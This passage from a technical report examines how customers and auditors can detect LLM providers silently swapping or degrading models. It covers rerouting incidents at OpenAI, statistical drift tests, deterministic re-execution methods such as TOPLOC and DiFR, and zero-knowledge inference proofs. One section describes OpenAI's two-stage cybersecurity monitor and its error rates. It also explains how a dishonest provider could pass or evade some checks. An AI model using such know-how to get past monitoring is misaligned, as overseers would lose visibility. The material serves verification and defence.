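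OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, half a year earlier. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the company had found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. The agent also lost accuracy each time it replaced a long conversation with a summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

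OpenAI's engineers could trace a complaint to the machine that handled the request. They also tested each type of hardware separately and compared the exact tokens the model received under software versions spanning several months. A customer might have noticed an answer switching into Korean, but could not have found out why.

### GPT-5.3-Codex requests that went to GPT-5.2

OpenAI has sometimes deliberately answered requests with a different model from the one the user chose. When it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, it announced in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that it might automatically send some requests to the older GPT-5.2 if its systems judged them to carry a higher cybersecurity risk.

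The rerouting was meant to prevent misuse. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy, meaning it might be able to automate serious attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model decides whether the material is harmful or risky. OpenAI uses the result for several purposes, including sending some traffic to less capable models.

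The monitor was bound to flag some innocent users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult, expert-labelled examples. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. It caught 88.8% of the model's risky responses, but only 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. These figures don't show how often the monitor flags ordinary developers, because their requests are mostly easier to judge but also much less likely to be dangerous. OpenAI chose to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk work.

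*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April 2026 guide to the system, refers to dozens of complaints about such cases on the project's GitHub page. It describes one user who was reorganising the interface of their own program and another who was taking part in a machine-learning competition. Users who thought OpenAI had misjudged them could report the mistake or apply for trusted access, which involved verifying their identity.

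The launch announcement disclosed the policy, but users did not necessarily learn when it applied to them. On 12 February, a Codex subscriber who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed it had become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the response's `model` field, according to the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The user later reported that the rerouting had returned even after they verified their identity. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted what appears to be a company statement about plans to add notices to all its Codex products. By April, users could see the rerouting in both a notice and the `model` field, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*.

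The `model` field is the easiest check, since any customer who logs API responses can record it. But customers could detect the rerouting this way only because OpenAI's servers filled in the field accurately. The provider writes this field, just as it writes the token counts, so customers can use it to detect substitutions made under a disclosed policy or by mistake, but not ones the provider wants to hide.

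OpenAI treats customers of its API differently. If their traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily cut off their access to the model and return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. The error interrupts their work, but they can't mistake it for an answer from the model they paid for.

OpenAI introduced a more open procedure for GPT-5.6. When a request needs a further safety check, the user sees a message that it may take longer and can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control", which does not rule out a switch for some other reason.

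### What users reported about GPT-5.6 Pro

In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT subscribers began to report a different mismatch. They had selected GPT-5.6 Pro, the most expensive option, and the interface still displayed that name. But they found a field called `resolved_model_slug` with the value `gpt-5-5-mini` in the data passing between their browser and OpenAI's servers. More than a dozen people described the problem in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Some of them had been using GPT-5.6 at a medium setting, not Pro.

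One of them also sent the same difficult prompt to five ChatGPT modes and ranked the answers without knowing which mode had produced each. The Pro answer came last. The user acknowledged that quality alone does not identify a model, and one prompt is a very small test. Another user reported that the model had called itself GPT-5.5-mini, but models' statements about their own identity are unreliable, as Cai and colleagues found. The field is the best evidence because many users independently found the same value. Its meaning is still uncertain, since OpenAI does not seem to have documented it. One subscriber asked the company directly whether GPT-5.5 mini had processed the requests.

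OpenAI did not answer that question in the thread. In the closing reply to *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, someone who appears to represent the company wrote that it might temporarily limit access to some models "based on account activity", even for paying subscribers, but declined to give details of the checks involved. OpenAI's help page *Troubleshooting model feature access* confirms that suspicious activity, such as repeated failed logins, "may prompt a temporary downgrade". So OpenAI has confirmed that it sometimes downgrades accounts, but not that this happened to the people in the thread or that GPT-5.5 mini answered them.

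The help page says that users may receive a notification when OpenAI limits their access. *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* describes one subscriber who saw a warning that someone else might be using the account and called it a false alarm. In the longer thread, most people who mentioned notices said they had seen none.

In an earlier case, a user reported in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* that they had chosen GPT-5.5 Thinking, but ChatGPT's interface labelled every response as coming from GPT-5.4 Thinking. The user then downloaded their account data and found GPT-5.5 Thinking listed as the default model and GPT-5.4 Thinking as the resolved model. This gave them a record to send to OpenAI's support staff, who had not followed up four days later.

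### Looking for change over time

A customer who wants to test whether a service has changed has to collect answers before suspecting a change. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to test an endpoint before they use it and to keep testing, because one successful check is weak evidence about later requests. They recommend repeating a small set of fingerprinting questions every day or every few thousand requests. They also suggest saving all raw responses, along with the model name, response time and token counts, so that others can re-examine the evidence.

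Their full procedure begins with at least 24 fingerprinting questions. The auditor then applies the two-sample test and runs a benchmark that the provider has not seen, in at least three separate sessions. If accuracy varies too much between sessions, or response times are too irregular, the provider may be switching between models. In about a third of the comparisons, the three resellers' response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's. A busy server can have the same effect, so irregular timing is better as a reason to investigate than as evidence of substitution.

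Zhang and colleagues designed this procedure to check resellers against the official service. A customer who wants to check the developer can instead compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, since the two-sample test needs only two sets of text. If the service returns log probabilities, they would allow a more sensitive comparison.

Small changes are expensive to detect. A standard formula gives the number of test questions needed on each date to have an 80% chance of noticing a change, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

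*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after the change. Suppose the 3% drop that Anthropic found had been a fall from 80% to 77%. The customer would need about 2,900 questions on each date to detect it, or somewhat fewer if the questions were the same both times. Fewer than 20 would be enough to detect a fall from 84% to 37%, like that of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical test. A customer can therefore expect to notice a large drop quickly but may never notice a small one.

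Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a daily test wrongly flags an honest service 3% of the time, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The customer should repeat a failed test before drawing any conclusion.

A confirmed change may also be an improvement, or one that the developer announced. The customer has to compare its date with release notes and changes to their own software. In the Claude Code case, a user who knew the default effort had changed on 4 March could have set it back to high and seen whether the problem went away. Users had no such clue for the bug of 26 March.

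### What pinned versions and change notices promise

A customer can pin a model by requesting a dated snapshot, if the developer offers one. A name without a date can point to different versions over time. In *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents* (2026), a company complained that `gpt-realtime-mini`, an OpenAI voice model, performed worse in non-English languages than the dated versions the company had used before. Someone replied that the undated name pointed to a version from December and that the company could still request the one from October 2025. They also recommended dated versions for commercial products.

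Pinning a model version protects a customer from an ordinary upgrade, but a model's name doesn't specify everything that affects its answers. The models involved in the Claude Code complaints kept their names throughout. Even a dated name doesn't specify the hardware or the software that picks the tokens, both of which contributed to the Codex complaints in 2025. The provider may also send a request to a different model for safety reasons, whichever model the customer chose. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have no dated snapshot to pin.

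Pinned versions also expire. On 1 May 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026) gave users of Copilot, its coding assistant, one month's warning that GitHub would remove the two models from nearly all of the product. It suggested GPT-5.5 as an alternative to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.3-Codex as an alternative to GPT-5.2-Codex. Such a notice does not guarantee that the replacement will behave in the same way. The company with the voice product had made this complaint, and asked OpenAI for more time when a listed replacement was not equivalent.

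When a provider retires a closed model, customers can no longer query it to test claims about it. Their only reference is the answers they collected while it was still on sale. Anyone who saved the weights of an open model, by contrast, can run it years later.

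## Re-running the computation to check it

Anyone who holds a model's weights can repeat the computation behind a particular answer from a provider and see whether the result is the same, as well as comparing the model's usual answers with the provider's. They need the full input (including any system prompt and formatting tokens), the settings, and the random seed that fixed the software's choices.

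The verifier can feed the prompt and the existing answer through the model together. A single pass gives the model's probabilities at every position, so the verifier does not have to generate the answer again one token at a time. According to *DiFR*, servers often process text three to five times as fast this way as when they generate it.

### Who can repeat a computation

A customer who wants to re-run an open-weight host's computation already has the prompt and can download the weights. The host also has to let the customer choose the seed, unless the customer asks for greedy decoding, which doesn't use one. Hosts can run the same check on their own servers to find faults. An auditor could run it on a closed model if the developer gave access to the weights and records.

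An ordinary customer of a closed model cannot re-run the computation because they don't have the weights, the provider's added instructions or the hidden reasoning. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so nobody can recompute the final answer without the reasoning that led to it.

An auditor with access to the reasoning could count its tokens. The auditor could also check that the named model generated them, which CoIn and PALACE cannot establish.

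### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in a 16-bit format:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. But 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds it back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

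A language model adds up long lists of products at every step. A GPU splits each list into parts, sums the parts in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the list depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. The same request can therefore give slightly different numbers when the server is busy and when it is quiet.

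These differences rarely change the next token, because one candidate is usually well ahead of the others. When two are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers to 350 requests run one at a time and again under normal load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon had little in common after the first mismatch.

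The length of an answer can change too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of competition mathematics in which output lengths varied by up to 9,000 tokens across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. At $30 per million tokens, an honest provider's bill for the same question could vary by up to $0.27.

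Most of this variation is not random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran two common serving programs unmodified. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical numbers when the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the batch size and the division of work among GPUs all stayed the same. The text of other requests in the batch never affected the results. The only random results came from some software for quantized models, in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

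*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that only 16 of 20 repeated runs of the same computation on a GPU matched token for token. The researchers attribute the four mismatches to the order of operations on the chip but have not identified the software routine responsible.

### TOPLOC's record of the largest values

One way to deal with rounding is to allow small differences and look for larger ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing the next token. The final layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of them for each token. Once every 32 tokens, the provider keeps the 128 largest and packs their positions and values into 258 bytes. For the 8,500 output tokens in the worked bill, the record would be about 69 kilobytes, compared with about 70 megabytes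 for all the final-layer activations.

TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier re-runs the text, finds the 128 largest values again and compares them with the record. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

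Ong and colleagues tested this on several models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software never had more than 28 mismatched exponents. Answers from the wrong model had at least 125, and adding a short system prompt that told the model to praise tacos produced at least 67. The tests produced no false alarms or missed substitutions.

The check was less reliable at detecting changes in numerical precision. It could detect a host that used 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, but the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers was small. *DiFR* later reported that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds did not work for detecting quantization. A matching record shows only that the text and the activations are consistent with each other, so a dishonest provider could pass even if the named model did not write the answer.

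*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how developers used TOPLOC to check answers from computers they did not control while training a reasoning model on those answers. Checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. The developers could also save time by checking only a random sample, since the computers' operators did not know which answers would be checked.

*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation in the model. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation. The method added about 0.3% to the response time of a model with eight billion parameters.

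### DiFR and the shared seed

*DiFR*, from November 2025, has two versions. Token-DiFR needs no record beyond the text and the seed. It relies on a common method of choosing tokens, in which the software adds random noise to the model's raw score for each candidate and picks the highest total:

total = raw score + temperature × noise

The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed gets the same noise. If the verifier's highest total belongs to the token the provider returned, the two agree. Otherwise, the verifier calculates a margin:

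margin = highest total in the re-run − total of the provider's token

Suppose "red" has a total of 5.10 in the re-run and "blue" has 5.08. If the provider returned "blue", the margin is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A margin of 3 would be much more suspicious. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens, limiting the influence of extreme values, and compares this average with those from honest runs.

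Honest providers and verifiers chose the same token more than 98% of the time. With a few thousand tokens, Token-DiFR can detect 8-bit quantization, which Zhu and colleagues' rank test mostly missed.

Activation-DiFR compares activations instead. The provider and the verifier each use the same random formula to compress the model's activations into a short list of numbers, and the verifier measures the distance between the two lists. Activations reveal a change even when the chosen token is the same, so this version needs far fewer tokens. It does not need the seed, but it cannot check how the software chose the tokens.

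Both versions separated 4-bit quantization from honest runs almost perfectly, Token-DiFR within 300 tokens and Activation-DiFR within two. Doing so with a false-alarm rate below 1% takes more tokens. The table gives the smallest tested number of tokens that gave nearly perfect detection under that limit for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
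| 4-bit weights | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| 8-bit storage of intermediate results | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 tokens | Not detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 tokens | Not detected |

Whether the check detects the small change in temperature depends on which runs the verifier accepts as honest. In these tests, the honest runs came from two types of GPU, and the variation between them hid the change. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, Token-DiFR could detect it with a few thousand tokens. The researchers also had to decide whether to count one serving program as honest, because its results differed about as much as those from the 8-bit storage. They left it out of their main tests, and a verifier who accepts it would have a less sensitive check.

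The researchers have not tested the method on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject. They propose that the provider also record how the software arrived at each token.

Customers can already use Token-DiFR with greedy decoding. In November 2025, the researchers checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 output tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit reference model. Silicon Flow advertised 8-bit precision, and its results were close to the 8-bit reference. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. A host could still treat greedy requests better than ordinary ones, so passing this test is weak evidence about the rest of its service.

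### Making every run identical

The verifier does not need a tolerance if the provider removes the numerical differences between runs. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this by fixing the GPU type, driver and all software, and by always adding numbers in the same order. In 10,000 runs on two computers with H100 GPUs, every result was identical. Results from an A100, an older GPU, never exactly matched those from an H100. The fixed order made the model only about 1.8% slower.

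Each request to EigenAI specifies the software, the GPU type, the seed and the method of choosing tokens. The operator runs it, signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes both texts in encrypted form. Anyone can challenge the result within a set period. A group of verifiers then decrypts the request inside trusted execution environments, repeats the computation and votes on whether the answers match. If fewer than two-thirds find a match, the operator loses a deposit. The operator's expected gain from cheating is:

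(1 − π) × *G* − π × *S*

Here π is the chance of a challenge, *G* is the gain if nobody challenges the result, and *S* is the lost deposit. If cheating gains $1 and the deposit is $100, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds 1 in 101. The formula assumes that a challenge always exposes a false answer.

Other systems lose more speed when they produce identical results. SGLang, a widely used serving program, has a deterministic mode. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. Their own system generates tokens at normal speed, then checks and corrects only the requests that need deterministic answers.

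A deterministic mode may also fail to give identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the numbers a model produces while writing an answer with those from a single pass over the finished text, which verifiers use to save time. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in all 384 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, it matched in only 5 or 192, depending on which software handled one part of the model. A verifier who demanded exact equality would have accused an honest host of cheating. The paper's own program, also called Vosti, matched in every test on seven models. It was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

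Cooper and colleagues extended exact matching to different types of GPU. Their software produced identical results for the model's largest matrix multiplications on the A100, L40S and H100, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method. It leaves other parts of the model unchanged, so it does not guarantee that a whole answer will match.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact re-running to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. All 2,100 training steps it re-ran matched exactly, and making them repeatable increased the running time by 9 to 13%.

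### Reproducing a chip's rounding

A verifier can also reproduce the provider's rounding errors without changing the provider's software. Badash and colleagues designed Hawkeye to do this for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs. They gave the chips chosen numbers and inferred from the results how the hardware groups, shortens and adds them. A100-generation chips add eight products to the running total in one step and eight more in the next, while H100-generation chips add all 16 in one step.

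The researchers built these rules into a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. On an Apple M4 Pro, it took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The researchers have not yet combined these multiplications into a complete language model.

Cankaya used an emulator to reproduce a full pass through Qwen3-4B on an ordinary processor. For one of the model's two main types of block, the results exactly matched those from A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For the other, more complicated type, all 71 million intermediate values matched at a length of 4,000 tokens. The emulator works only for NVIDIA chips and does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.

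The provider can keep its normal software and speed as long as the software avoids the truly random additions. The provider has to record the batch size at each step and disclose the exact weights, GPU type, software versions and division of work among GPUs. It can also save a hash of the activations from one late step. Those activations depend on nearly all the earlier computation, so the verifier can use the hash to check that computation without the provider storing the other activations.

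The verifier need not repeat every request. If a share *p* of the provider's records is false, the chance that a random sample of *k* includes at least one of them is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 3,200 records has about a 96% chance of including a false one. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do the arithmetic for such a sample in a day if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests average 6,000 tokens. Emulating the rounding would raise the number of processors to at least 30.

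That estimate requires a much faster emulator than Hawkeye's. At the speed Badash and colleagues measured, emulating the same sample would take about 16,000 Apple M4 Pro processors a full day. They had not optimised their emulator, and a verifier with the right GPUs would not need one. But the gap is so large that how much computation emulation would take is very uncertain.

### Storage, computing and disclosure

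Every complete method requires the verifier to have the weights, the input and the output. The table compares what else each method requires. Hawkeye is not in the table because it reproduces only one part of the computation.

| Method | What the provider stores | The verifier's computing | Further disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | One pass over the text | Number format |
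| Token-DiFR | The seed | One pass over the text, for hundreds or thousands of tokens | Seed, settings and method of choosing tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | About 0.3 to 7 bytes per token in most tests | One pass over the text, for a few tokens | Number format and the compression formula |
| EigenAI | The encrypted request and answer, with a signed receipt | A full repeat on the same type of GPU, after a challenge | GPU type, software, seed and settings |
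| Cankaya's method | The batch size at each step and a hash | A repeat on the same type of GPU, or slow emulation | GPU type, software and division of work among GPUs |

Token-DiFR is the most practical of these methods for a customer of an open-weight host. The host stores almost nothing extra, and anyone with a GPU that can run the model can process a few thousand tokens with little compute. The exact methods suit an auditor who can obtain detailed records from the provider, such as an inspector checking a data centre. A developer of closed models would have to let that auditor run the weights, unless it used a cryptographic proof.

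### What a mismatch means

A mismatch shows that the provider's computation differed from the verifier's, but the verifier may have run the wrong one. For example, Cerebras and DeepInfra formatted conversations with an older template that contained an older system prompt. DiFR suggests that this explains much of the difference it found at those two hosts, which may have been running the correct weights.

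Even the date can cause a mismatch. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so a request repeated the next day has a slightly different input. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused up to 37.6% of prompts to produce different answers on different GPUs. The differences looked like a hardware problem until the researchers held the date constant.

A large mismatch is not necessarily more serious than a small one. In the DiFR tests on Llama 3.1 8B, using the wrong seed produced an average margin of 0.51, compared with 0.04 for 4-bit quantization. A host that served the right model but recorded the wrong seed would therefore show a much larger mismatch than one that secretly quantized the model to 4 bits.

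An exact check fails if even one bit differs, so it cannot distinguish harmless errors from serious ones by their size. Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory had caused some of their mismatches, and they now require operators to turn on error correction. Without it, an honest EigenAI operator could lose a deposit because of a bad memory chip.

The verifier can often find an honest configuration error by repeating the computation with one setting changed at a time. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's software changed a model's activations by 1 to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 didn't change them. If an answer can't be reproduced under the declared version but matches exactly under an older one, the provider probably forgot to update a server or its records. If no plausible configuration reproduces the answer, the verifier has much stronger grounds to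 suspect that the provider ran a different model.

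## Cryptographic proofs that a model produced an answer

Customers of closed models cannot re-run a computation because developers do not give them the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider does the extra work instead and sends mathematical evidence with the answer. Anyone can check that evidence without seeing the weights or the hidden reasoning. The main obstacle is that producing a proof still takes far more computing than producing the answer.

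### From commitment to proof

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes the usual sequence:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a hash.
2. A customer sends a request, and the provider runs the model.
3. The provider returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it from that request.
4. The customer runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof, using only the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof itself.

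The proof hides the provider's secrets from whoever checks it, but the provider still reads the customer's prompt.

A proof system needs two properties to be useful here. Soundness means that a provider cannot get a false claim accepted, except with a negligible probability. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, a system by another researcher of that name, writes this as:

Pr[the verifier accepts *y* although *y* ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ a negligible number

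Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the claimed answer and *f* is the model with the committed weights. For a 32-layer model, NanoZK's bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Cryptographers define this property with an imaginary program, called a simulator, that has no access to the secrets. If the simulator could produce something nobody can distinguish from a real proof, then real proofs cannot reveal the secrets.

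A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) describes a system whose proofs reveal a little about the numbers inside the computation. About 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits auditors of open-weight models.

### How a short check covers a long calculation

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Checking a product is much easier than computing it. Suppose a provider claims that:

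- *X* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *W* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- their product *Y* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The verifier picks a random number *z* and combines the four entries of *Y* into one. With *z* = 10, this gives 19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539. The verifier can get the same number from *X* and *W* without multiplying the matrices, by combining each column of *X* and each row of *W* first:

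(1 + 3 × 100) × (5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100) × (7 + 8 × 10) = 19,565 + 34,974 = 54,539

If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50 for the last entry, the first calculation would have given 55,539. A wrong product can pass for only a few values of *z*, because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. In a real proof, the provider must commit to the matrices before it learns *z*. The software usually computes *z* by hashing those commitments. The check runs on the committed values, so the verifier never sees the matrices.

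Wang applied this technique to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. One step in the model multiplies a 24-by-7,168 matrix by a 7,168-by-512 matrix, which takes about 88 million multiplications of single numbers. The work needed to check the product grows with the size of the two matrices, which together have about 3.8 million entries. The product has 12,288 entries, so if *z* could take 2⁶⁴ values, a wrong product would pass the check less than once in a quadrillion tries.

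Even with this shortcut, proving that single multiplication took almost 57 hours (204,138 seconds) on a workstation. Verifying the proof took a third of a second. Wang's software ran the proofs on an ordinary processor, and a GPU version might be several orders of magnitude faster. But the model performs many such multiplications for every answer, along with other operations that are less suited to this kind of proof.

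Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they usually replace functions such as exponentials and square roots with lookup tables. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 entries each. The rest of the model also has to be converted to whole numbers, which increased the size of DeepSeek-V3's files from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes.

### Costs from 2024 to 2026

zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published in 2024, was an early system for models of a realistic size. It needed 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one forward pass, a single run of text through the model, for a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

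A model makes a forward pass for every token it writes, so proving each pass would take a lot of computation for long answers. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving that the model produced the finished text, instead of proving each step of writing it. The system proved answers from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute and from Gemma 3 at about 86, and verification took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. At the Gemma rate, the 8,500 output tokens in the worked bill would take about 99 minutes to prove, and frontier models are much larger. Spreading the work across several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

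Anthropic's FlashProve works with a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to *Sable*, FlashProve can prove in zero knowledge that the model produced an answer, using a 4-bit version of the weights that a third party released. Proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an efficient server needs to read the same text in a single pass.

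*Seal, Then Sample*, from September 2026, reduces the cost by proving only part of the computation. The provider divides the model into sections and "seals" the run by committing to the numbers that pass between them. It then proves the first and last sections and a random selection of the others. For Llama 2 70B, the whole process took about 13.9 hours for one inference with room for just eight tokens of text:

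| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Running a whole-number version of the model | 48,706 seconds (13.5 hours) |
| Sealing 163 sections and proving five | 1,259 seconds (21 minutes) |
| Verifying the proof | 46 seconds |

Most of the time went on running the model, because the whole-number version was slow and ran on ordinary processors. The proof was comparatively quick because it covered so little. The sample included only three of the 161 optional sections, so a single bad section among them would have had a 1.9% chance of being detected. At those odds, even if every answer were audited, a fine would have to exceed about 54 times the gain from cheating to deter a provider. The odds also depend on a source outside the provider making the random selection after the provider has sealed the run.

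Full coverage takes much longer. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, sealing and proving seven of 47 sections took 277 seconds, while proving all 47 took 1,256. The prototype is not zero-knowledge at either setting, so it could not protect a closed model's weights. TrueOpen, the company behind the research, plans to use the protocol in its own network.

The experiments also showed that the whole-number version of TinyLlama and the original ranked the same token as most likely to come next in about 85% of positions. More computing would not solve this mismatch, so a valid proof about the whole-number version can still be weak evidence of the answer a customer would get from the original.

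### How FlashProve-Next leaves normal serving unchanged

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a three-stage system to prove answers from the model that the provider actually runs. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's despite its name.

First, the provider publishes a commitment called `model_id`. It covers the weights in their deployed format, the hidden system prompt, the reasoning effort settings and the rule for choosing tokens. It also fixes how much rounding error each type of operation may have. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B, the commitment took 94 seconds and its proof took about an hour.

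Next, the provider serves customers with its normal software and the usual floating-point arithmetic. Extra code records each operation's inputs and outputs without changing them.

Once the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record with a Merkle tree. A hash of the commitment, the request and the full answer determines which parts of the record to sample. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that those parts are correct.

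The proof checks a sampled operation by recomputing it from its recorded inputs and testing whether the recorded output is within the permitted rounding error. Each check starts from recorded numbers, so small errors do not build up across layers as they would in a separate whole-number model.

The proved statement includes the usage figures as well as the answer, so the proof can show that the committed model generated the billed number of reasoning tokens. It does not show that the task needed that many.

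The rounding limits must be loose enough for every honest run to pass. In tests on five models, the system wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. In an earlier test on Qwen3-0.6B, a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used program for running models, produced errors up to 31 times the limit, so an honest provider that left the setting on would have failed. Complying with the rounding limits slowed the server by 1.2 to 2.7%, and recording the numbers reduced the throughput of a larger model, Qwen3-4B, by 1 to 13%.

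If proofs sometimes failed for honest providers, that would also weaken secrecy. Whether a proof succeeded would depend on hidden numbers inside the model, so someone who sent enough requests could learn about those numbers from the pattern of failures. Song therefore aims for no numerical failures at all, rather than a low rate.

### Why 105 samples are enough, or 691

FlashProve-Next samples from three pools: the computation that processes the input, the computation that generates the output, and the choices of individual tokens. In the first two, an operation's chance of selection is proportional to the amount of computation it requires. The provider and its customers agree on a threshold, the share of incorrect computation or token choices that the proof must be able to rule out.

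With the default threshold of one half, each sample has at least a 1 in 2 chance of landing on something bad if half or more of the pool is bad. The chance that all 105 samples miss is at most:

(1/2)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

That would be far more than enough for a single attempt. But the samples depend on the provider's own commitment, so a dishonest provider could discard an unfavourable one and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, which is about 18 billion billion. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then no more than:

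2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

The target is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The sampling uses half of that allowance and leaves the rest for other possible errors in the proof. With 104 samples, the sampling would use the whole allowance.

A lower threshold needs more samples because each one is less likely to land on a bad part. If one tenth of a pool is bad, a sample misses with probability 0.9, and 0.9⁶⁹¹ is the first power of 0.9 that falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁵. In general, the number of samples *k* for a threshold *s* is the smallest that satisfies:

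(1 − *s*)^*k* ≤ 2⁻¹⁰⁵

| Threshold | Samples per pool | Samples in all three pools | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 3/10 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 1/5 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 1/10 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Departures below the threshold may go undetected, so a valid proof at the default setting does not establish that the whole answer came from the committed model.

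Song chose a threshold of one half to catch wholesale changes. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the model with another or quantizing its weights to 4 or 8 bits made all of the computation count as bad, far above any of these thresholds. A customer worried about smaller changes would have to ask for a lower threshold, and someone would have to pay for the longer proofs.

### How far the tests have gone

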